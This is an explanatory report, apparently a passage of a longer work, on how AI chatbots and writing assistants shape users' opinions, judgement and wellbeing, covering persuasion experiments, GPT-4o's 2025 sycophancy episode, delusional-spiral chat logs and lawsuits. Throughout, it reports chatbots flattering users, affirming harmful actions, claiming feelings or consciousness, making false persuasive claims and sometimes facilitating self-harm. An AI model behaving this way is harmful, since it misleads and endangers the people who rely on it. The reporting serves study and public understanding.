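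In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant, running on GPT-3.5, that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests. On a five-point scale, the attitudes of people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than those of people who wrote alone. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people with the assistant who accepted none of its words.

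The second experiment measured the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote, which fixed the main weakness of the 2023 study. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4, and it leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who used it moved towards its position, while people who wrote alone did not move. Most users again called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most flatly denied that it had influenced them.

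The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started writing and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Naaman said that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones help people resist misinformation.

One possible reason is that misinformation consists of particular false claims, which a forewarned reader can look out for, whereas a writer who knows that the suggestions favor one side still can't tell which of her points she would have thought of without them. The researchers may also have missed a small benefit from the warnings, because they divided 1,097 people among several conditions and four topics. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to each suggestion to have any effect.

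Naaman calls this kind of influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. The description only partly fits, because the suggestions offered reasons and people used their judgement to accept some and reject others. But they couldn't judge how the suggestions had been selected, since they never saw the arguments that the assistant had instructions to leave out.

The researchers built these assistants to be strongly one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended view. An ordinary email program is unlikely to be so one-sided, so its effect on a single message should be smaller. But people use such programs every day, and the experiments measured attitudes only shortly after one piece of writing, so it is unclear whether repeated small effects would add up or cancel out.

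### Why writing with the assistant changes minds

To test whether the suggestions changed opinions simply because they contained good arguments, Williams-Ceci and her colleagues gave a third group in the standardised testing experiment a list of the assistant's arguments to read before writing without help. The list moved opinions less than the live suggestions did, so the content alone doesn't seem to account for the whole effect. The comparison is imperfect because people can skim a list, whereas a suggestion arrives when the writer is stuck and appears where they are already looking. The same argument may persuade more as a suggestion because it gets more attention.

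People may accept text they wouldn't have written because it saves effort. In the 2023 experiment, participants who finished their posts in under 160 seconds leaned further towards the assistant's side than those who took four to six minutes. But the slower writers still leaned that way, and the assistant saved little work. Bhat and colleagues found that people took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, because reading and judging the suggestions took up much of the time they saved on typing. Saving effort also doesn't easily explain why people later agreed with the text in a survey, where agreeing took no less effort than disagreeing.

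The remaining explanations concern how writing affects the writer. According to self-perception theory, people work out their attitudes partly by observing their own behaviour, so someone who has just written a paragraph against fracking may conclude that she opposes it. Alternatively, she may feel uncomfortable that the paragraph conflicts with her opinion, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and change her opinion because the paragraph is already written. A simpler possibility is that the arguments she has just read and written about come to mind more easily when she answers the survey.

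The first two of these ideas could still explain the shift in people who accepted no suggestions, even though they wrote every word themselves. The logs from the 2023 experiment suggest that people take up an assistant's topics in their own words, so an essay can be slanted even if the writer never accepts a suggestion. If easier recall is the whole explanation, the shift should fade as other arguments come back to mind. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to settle which explanation is right. The answer would affect the choice of safeguard. For example, hiding suggestions until the writer has listed her own points might help if the problem is which arguments come to mind, but would do less if she comes to believe what she has written.

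### Persuasion in a full conversation

Companions mostly influence people by talking to them, and the largest experiments on persuasion by conversation are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults exchange messages with one of 19 language models, each instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and in the average condition the model moved them 9.4 points towards its side. The slanted writing assistant moved people nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or about 12% of the range, so its effect seems roughly similar in size, even though it never openly argued with anyone. The comparison is loose because the topics and questions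 differed.

A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. The most persuasive of eight strategies was to give the person plenty of facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model's only instruction was to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values were less persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

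Training also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind, rather than how much people would like it. They then had a chat model write at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o, so a company or political group wouldn't need one of the largest models to build an effective persuader.

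The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. When GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up was no more convincing than one that wasn't. A model that has to make many claims probably runs out of true ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, and stayed ahead after the debaters practised against the AI in coaching sessions. But the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of the debaters' messages. Without those limits, it sent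 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Participants were also poor at noticing when they had been misled. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

Much of the persuasive effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could no longer detect. These figures come from short conversations with a stranger. A companion can return to a subject every evening, and neither set of experiments tested the effect of repetition.

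None of the writing or persuasion experiments used a companion. The 2025 experiments are somewhat reassuring about memory, because giving the models information about the participant added less than half a point to their effect on average. But that information consisted of the participant's opinion, their reasons for it and some demographic details, and included nothing like Mara's record of the quarrel with Anna. The participants also had no bond with the model, and Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that persuasive messages can work unusually well within existing relationships.

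An experiment with spoken conversation comes closer to the conditions of a real-time companion. For *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 616 British adults either to record their views on feminism or to discuss it aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which they could interrupt. They measured views on a scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). A model instructed to hold that feminism has not gone far enough moved people 0.96 points towards that view, while a model instructed to hold the opposite view moved them 0.38 points the other way. A model given no position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

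That last result matters most for companions, because nobody had told the model to take a side. Its training may have biased it toward one side, or good arguments for that side may be easier to find. The experiment also covered only one topic and one model. Flattery was not associated with changes of opinion, but more than nine in ten conversations contained it, so there were few without it for comparison.

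### Accepting wrong answers

Reasoning puzzles have correct answers, unlike opinions about feminism, where a change of mind is not necessarily a mistake. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

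Participants could consult or ignore a chatbot that the researchers had rigged to answer some questions wrongly. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people consulted it more than half the time and, when they did, adopted its wrong answers more than 80% of the time. Across all three experiments the figure was somewhat lower. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* quotes an Ars Technica report that people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over the arithmetic but still decides what to calculate.

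Money and feedback raised the share of wrong AI answers that people rejected from 20% to 42% in the third experiment, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Half of the 450 participants earned a 20-cent bonus for each right answer and learned at once whether each answer was correct. Users of companions rarely get such feedback. If Mara gives bad advice about Anna, the user may not find out for months, and may never know whether different advice would have worked better.

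The acceptance rates include people who would have got these questions wrong without help, since the test consists of misleading questions. Trusting the chatbot was also not obviously foolish, because chatbots are usually right about puzzles like these and participants had no reason to suspect that this one was rigged. The experiments show that people often don't check answers when the stakes are low and checking is least worth the trouble. Someone who copies an answer for a few cents may check more carefully before signing a lease.

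Advice can also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have a financial reason to be accurate.

### Less effort and lost skill

A person who copies an answer puts less effort into that question, but may be just as able to solve the next one alone. To show a loss of skill, researchers have to test people again without the AI, preferably after some time. Changed opinions don't necessarily reflect less effort either. The writers in the 2023 experiment changed their views even though they spent nearly as long on their posts as people without help.

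In a widely discussed study cited by Bhat and colleagues, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded brain activity during essay writing and found weaker connectivity in people using a language model. They called the result "cognitive debt", which suggests harm that appears later. But the study had only 54 participants, and 18 of them returned for the final session, in which people switched between writing with and without the model. We would also expect lower brain activity if people were simply doing less of the work, so the finding doesn't by itself show that they had become worse at writing.

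Schoolwork provides more direct evidence about learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. The decline in retention varied with age and supervision. The paper attributes it to students handing the reasoning over to AI, noting that calculators and search engines had not caused a similar decline. That explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the pattern of results, which is weaker evidence than watching students copy answers and then testing them. Never learning a method is also different from losing a skill one already had.

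The clinicians who became worse at finding tumours unaided are a better example of loss, because they could already do the job. But that result concerns one specialised visual task. A companion might take over abilities such as deciding whether to apologise to a sister and finding the words for it. A decline in those abilities would be harder to measure than missed tumours, because researchers would have to follow people's relationships for months to detect it.

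## GPT-4o's excessive agreement and its withdrawal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o that tended to agree with whatever its user already thought. OpenAI did not intend this, unlike the researchers who deliberately built slanted writing assistants. GPT-4o had been running in ChatGPT since May 2024, and many people had come to treat it as a friend.

### Four days in April

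OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the hidden instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

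OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a statement the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. In a longer account, the company said that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

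A small change in weights could do this. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 3 points lower on users' ratings. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank reply scores 0.2 points higher overall (0.8 − 0.6). If they count for 30%, it scores 0.2 points lower (0.7 − 0.9), and training starts to favour flattery.

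Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether people liked the replies, and the new training signal had made the replies more likeable. OpenAI also found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

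### Advice about a quarrel

Restoring the earlier GPT-4o did not turn it into a frank adviser, and its competitors were not frank either. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. (An October 2025 version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues put this at 50% and had one experiment fewer, so both sets of figures are in circulation.)

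The test material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as lying about having sent documents. On ordinary requests for advice, the gap between models and humans was 48%. The headline figure is close to the average of these three numbers, so it seems to mean percentage points. It depends partly on the choice of Reddit posts, which set the rate at which humans sided with the poster to zero. The forum's users may have unusual standards, but the result held when the researchers used other people's judgements instead.

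The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the one closest to using a companion, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the affirming model were 1.04 points surer that they were right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than those who talked to the disapproving one. Effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. Affirming replies lowered willingness to make amends by 1.45 and 1.03 points. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

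People rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more inclined to come back to it with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair". Neither a warm, human tone nor being told the reply came from a human changed how right people felt or whether they wanted to make amends, though they trusted the supposed human more. If this applies to Mara, the companion from the earlier example, making her less warm or adding a reminder that she is a machine would do little good as long as she kept agreeing.

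One likely reason for the effect is that the affirming replies mentioned the other person less often. A user who hears only that her anger makes sense is not encouraged to consider how Anna saw the quarrel.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effects of agreement and disapproval, and Cheng and colleagues can't say how much each contributed. They also measured people's intentions immediately after a short conversation, and some of those who felt unrepentant then may have apologised later.

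### How a belief can grow turn by turn

Conversations with AI companions usually run longer than eight turns. To see how agreement can affect a longer conversation, suppose a gardener named Leo tells a sycophantic chatbot that the tomato plants beside his radio are taller than the rest, and asks whether music could be helping.

The chatbot calls this a sharp observation and says that plants may respond to vibration. When Leo mentions that he mostly plays jazz, it suggests that irregular rhythms could stimulate growth better than steady ones, a theory he hadn't thought of. He then remembers that the radio stands by the sunniest window. A sensible friend would stop him there, but the chatbot replies that sunlight alone is unlikely to explain such a striking difference. When Leo says he feels a bit silly, it tells him that people who notice things first often feel that way. By the end of the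 evening, he is drafting a talk for his gardening club.

Each reply continues the conversation so far, so after ten enthusiastic replies, an eleventh is more likely than sudden doubt. If the app then saves a note such as "User discovered that jazz makes tomatoes grow faster", it records Leo's question as a fact and can carry the belief into next week's chat.

Leo may also treat each reply as a new opinion. Suppose he starts by giving his idea a 10% chance of being true, and thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each agreement then doubles his odds. After five agreements, the odds have risen from 1:9 to 32:9, and he is 78% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed with whatever he said, its agreement is no evidence that the idea is true, and he should still be at 10%.

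*Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on how chatbots might contribute to delusions, adds that feeling understood can draw people in regardless of what the chatbot is agreeing with. It also points out that researchers use "sycophancy" for several things, including endorsing a belief, elaborating on it, gushing and mirroring the user's emotions. Leo's chatbot did nearly all of these. If a developer trained it only to gush less, it might still calmly supply theories about jazz, which probably did more to convince him than the compliments.

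Leo can test his belief by moving the radio, but someone who comes to believe that strangers are following them, or that a chatbot has become conscious, cannot test that belief as easily.

### The logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking. Some believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or had supernatural powers, and one tried to found a church. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats whose model the researchers could identify.

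The researchers had another language model label every message. This model found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5%, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% it implied that it had feelings or consciousness. The chatbots often rephrased what the user had said, called it unique and said it had enormous implications, much as Leo's chatbot did with his tomatoes.

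Romantic messages and claims of consciousness tended to occur together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking. But someone already absorbed in a conversation is more likely both to declare love and to continue, so the messages may not have affected its length.

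Some users made their own substitute for memory between conversations. One asked the chatbot for a ritual text that would preserve its personality, pasted the text into many new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot told the user that the text had caused "emergent behavior". It was describing the effect of instructions it had written, but the user took the claim as evidence that a consciousness was surviving from one chat to the next.

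The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot.

These numbers come from people whom the researchers chose because something had gone badly wrong, so they can't show how often chatbots behave this way with everyone else. Without a comparison group, they also can't show that sycophancy distinguishes these conversations from ordinary ones. Some of the labels are wrong too. Two researchers read all 133 messages that the model had marked as expressing violent thoughts and agreed with only 82 of the labels. The logs also don't show that GPT-4o was unusual, because Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusional content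 in conversations with its successor, GPT-5, and had too few of those to compare the two models.

### Triggering, worsening and accompanying illness

News reports often call cases like these "AI psychosis". The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023, before the term came into use, that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis.

A chatbot triggers an illness if the person would otherwise have stayed well, or at least stayed well for longer. It worsens an illness if the person was already unwell and the conversations made a delusion firmer, more elaborate or more dangerous. It merely accompanies an illness if the person would have had much the same delusion anyway, but about something else. People have long had delusions about the technology around them. In 1919, a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that a distant machine was influencing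 them, though nobody thinks such a machine made them ill.

Some reported cases seem to fit each of the first two possibilities. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, reported in 2025 that he had treated 12 patients with psychosis-like symptoms connected to long chatbot use. Most were young adults with existing vulnerabilities. Doctors at the same university described a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot is more likely to have triggered the psychosis in her case, but people also have first episodes without using a chatbot, and someone at the start of an episode may begin to use one obsessively. A transcript can show that a chatbot endorsed a delusion, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. To study that, researchers would need to compare rates of new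 illness in otherwise similar people who do and don't use chatbots heavily.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reports on a review that links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worse psychiatric symptoms and self-harm. The review also links these relationships to short-term relief from loneliness. The claim in the article's headline that the chatbots "appear to be causing" the harms is stronger than the links the review describes.

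Psychiatrists have also objected to the term "AI psychosis". It is not a recognised diagnosis. Most of the reported cases involve only delusions, whereas psychosis usually involves other symptoms too, such as hallucinations and disorganised thinking. The term also suggests that AI is the cause, which is disputed. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom without implying a diagnosis.

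### Weakened judgement in ordinary conversations

Delusions are an extreme case. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for milder problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain, two of its four authors, worked at Anthropic.

They count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because one can rarely tell someone's real values from a transcript, they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause disempowerment. Claude rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". A conversation would score "none" if a user asked whether her partner was manipulative and got balanced advice, and "severe" if Claude confirmed a user's delusion.

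Anthropic found severe potential to distort users' beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude. The figure was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and about 1 in 6,000 for actions. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Claude most often risked distorting the user's view of what someone else was thinking or feeling. It did this mainly by endorsing what users already believed, and sometimes by calling a person they had described "toxic" or "narcissistic". If Claude said this about Anna, it would be judging her only from her sister's account of a quarrel.

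In fewer cases, users seem to have acted on Claude's responses. About 1 in 2,100 conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and about 1 in 5,600 contained signs that a user had done something inconsistent with their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

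Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings fell below average when users had already acted against their values, but users who had acted on a false belief still rated the conversation favourably. This is a serious problem for any developer who relies on ratings, because the users a chatbot has misled most may be among those who rate it most highly.

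Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't tell whether the model changed, people began to confide in it more, or different people began leaving ratings. The rates themselves may also be inaccurate. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so "severe" could often have been "moderate". Most of the users actively asked for the verdicts and scripts they got. Anthropic concludes that less sycophancy would help but would not be enough. That seems right, since a chatbot can write someone's apology for them without flattering them.

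### OpenAI's estimates of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% sent messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Its estimate for heightened emotional attachment was also 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

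At rates this low, small errors matter. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in every 2,000 unaffected users would produce a rate of 0.05% even if nobody was ill. It could also miss people who use euphemisms for suicide, a problem Moore and colleagues had with their own labels. The figures also count users in distress whatever the cause, and any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are psychotic or suicidal. The estimates do show how often ChatGPT has to respond well to someone in a crisis. If it gave a harmful answer to 1% of the people who showed suicidal intent, that would be about 12,000 people a week.

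### Raine v. OpenAI

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it about suicidal thoughts by November. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged those thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. They also allege that OpenAI shortened its safety testing, removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide, designed the model to foster attachment, and did nothing when its monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages.

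OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. In its November 2025 reply, it said Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and had looked for information elsewhere, including from another AI system. It said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had got around its warnings by saying, for example, that he was building a character. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

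The case is ongoing. Some of the two sides' claims are compatible, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still say harmful things in between, as happened with some of the people in Moore and colleagues' logs. The hardest question may be whether Adam would have lived without ChatGPT, for the same reasons that triggering is so hard to establish. The April 2025 update can't have played a part, because he died on April 11, two weeks before its release. The lawsuit is about the earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered more balanced. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that include dependency, delusions and suicide.

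### The replacement of August 2025

OpenAI had already tried to retire GPT-4o before the Raines sued. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, the older models disappeared from each consumer's account as soon as the new one arrived. Willison pointed out that there was no transition period. Old conversations with GPT-4o now opened in GPT-5.

Many users were furious. "4o wasn't just a tool for me," one wrote in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The user credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression. Within days Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by August 12 every paying user could select it. According to VentureBeat, he also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. Free users didn't get it back, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts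 GPT-5 limits* reports, so anyone attached to it had to pay at least $20 a month. Altman wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and that this made him uneasy.

### Grief after an update

Something similar had happened to Replika users in February 2023. After Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic roleplay, including for adult subscribers outside Italy. Some users experienced the change as a rejection by their AI partner.

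Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared the two events, as Boles (2026) describes in *Chatbot attachment issues*. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss became more common in both forums, and people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Around 20% of Replika posts and 15% of ChatGPT posts about losing an attachment also mentioned mental health, with phrases like "can't cope".

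The posts are good evidence that some users felt a real loss, since complaints about ordinary software rarely read like this, but they are much weaker evidence of how many did. People who post on such forums tend to be unusually heavy users, and an unpopular change may bring in new posters just to complain. The researchers also counted words and did not assess anyone clinically. De Freitas expects the average user to react less strongly. He doesn't regard attachment to an AI as a problem in itself, and thinks it can give people a sense of security. He thinks the danger is that it exposes them to whatever the company decides to do next.

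Grief over GPT-4o doesn't show that the model was good for the people who missed it. Users reportedly found GPT-5 colder and less sycophantic, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also preferred the model that made them less willing to apologise. But losing a model can harm users even if its replacement gives better advice. Many of the users in Moore and colleagues' logs feared that OpenAI would erase "their" chatbot, and the researchers thought this fear fed delusions about AI developers. One user believed that the company was committing genocide against conscious machines, a belief that a model's sudden retirement could seem to confirm.

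### Retirement in 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now offered more warmth and let people adjust their tone. The 0.1% figure understates demand because free users had been unable to choose GPT-4o for months. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some of them protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

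The retirement went ahead, but business customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and software developers could still pay to run it in their own apps. Developers' access is ending too. OpenAI planned to switch off the oldest version on October 23, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 14, 2027 as the date for the remaining versions.

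A campaign called Keep4o was still active in October, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough computing power could use to run it. The supporter compared this to asking for a cooked dish without the recipe. Publishing the weights would protect people from losing the model again, and OpenAI would no longer have to run it for them, but nobody would be able to withdraw it. OpenAI was able to undo the April 2025 update in about a day because it controlled every copy of the model that people were talking to.

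## Loneliness and dependence in the four-week ChatGPT trial and longer studies

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a randomised trial of the effects of talking to GPT-4o for four weeks, months before users protested against its first removal. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent than the rest, but the trial couldn't show whether ChatGPT was the cause.

### Four weeks with GPT-4o

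Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation. The open-ended group chose their own topics, while the other two groups received a new prompt each day, one on personal matters and the other on non-personal matters. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

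The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive or otherwise unhealthy use. The assigned modes and topics had no significant effect on any of these. But participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse results, regardless of condition. Those who trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive also tended to report more dependence and problematic use.

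Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the random assignment can show only whether some ways of using it are better than others. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) note that participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Without a group that did not use chatbots, the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change, and the time of year might explain both.

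The trial could also have missed modest differences between conditions. With about 327 people in each mode, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two modes, or a somewhat smaller one if the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores. A difference of 0.22 standard deviations is about as large as the effect of the slanted writing assistant in the 2023 experiment. Five minutes a day may also be too little for a tone of voice to matter. The assigned mode had no detectable effect on the outcomes, but Fang and colleagues did find that it changed how both the chatbot and the participants behaved. British researchers have since varied how much relationship-seeking behavior a model shows, which tests the effect of a companion's warmth more directly than changing its voice does.

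OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to voice. It reports that people in the trial who used voice had better emotional well-being once the researchers controlled for how long they had used ChatGPT. This adjustment can mislead, because using voice or text may itself affect how long people spend. Suppose an engaging voice keeps even contented people chatting for half an hour, while only very lonely people type for that long. Among people who used ChatGPT for half an hour, the voice group would then look happier, even if voice had not improved anyone's well-being.

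### Why the heavier users may have done worse

The researchers randomly assigned each person's mode and topic, but participants decided how much time to spend beyond the minimum of five minutes a day. So even though the trial was randomised, the link it found between heavy use and loneliness is only a correlation, like one from a survey, and doesn't establish that heavy use caused the loneliness.

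Suppose a participant's boyfriend moves out in the second week. She starts talking to ChatGPT for an hour every evening, and by day 28 she is much lonelier than on day 1. The data would show a heavy user who became lonelier. Adjusting for her loneliness on day 1 wouldn't account for the breakup, which came later. ChatGPT may have made her lonelier by keeping her from calling a friend, or less lonely than she would otherwise have been by giving her something to talk to at midnight. The correlation between use and loneliness would look much the same in either case.

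The associations were also small. Guingrich and Graziano put the coefficients linking time spent to the four outcomes at 0.03 to 0.06. A small association across a whole sample doesn't rule out large effects on a few people, but it gives no reason to expect that an extra ten minutes a day would noticeably change the average user's life.

To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign the amount of use. They could tell some people to talk for five minutes and others for an hour, although few would talk for an hour if they didn't want to. Zhao and colleagues assigned people to give up AI assistants, but most of them were not companion users.

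### Voice conversations outside the trial

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT users, especially those who used Advanced Voice Mode, the version that handled sound within a single model. They wrote 25 classifiers, each instructing a language model to look for one sign of emotion or attachment, such as a user expressing loneliness or the chatbot calling someone "honey". They ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without any employee having to read them.

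In an early sample of 398,707 conversations, voice triggered most of the classifiers between 3 and 10 times as often as text did. These users had chosen how to communicate, so the gap may reflect what they wanted to do rather than an emotional effect of talking aloud. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet formula, for example, will probably type. ChatGPT's original voice system triggered the classifiers slightly more often than the new, more natural-sounding one, so more natural speech doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the mode made no significant difference to loneliness or dependence.

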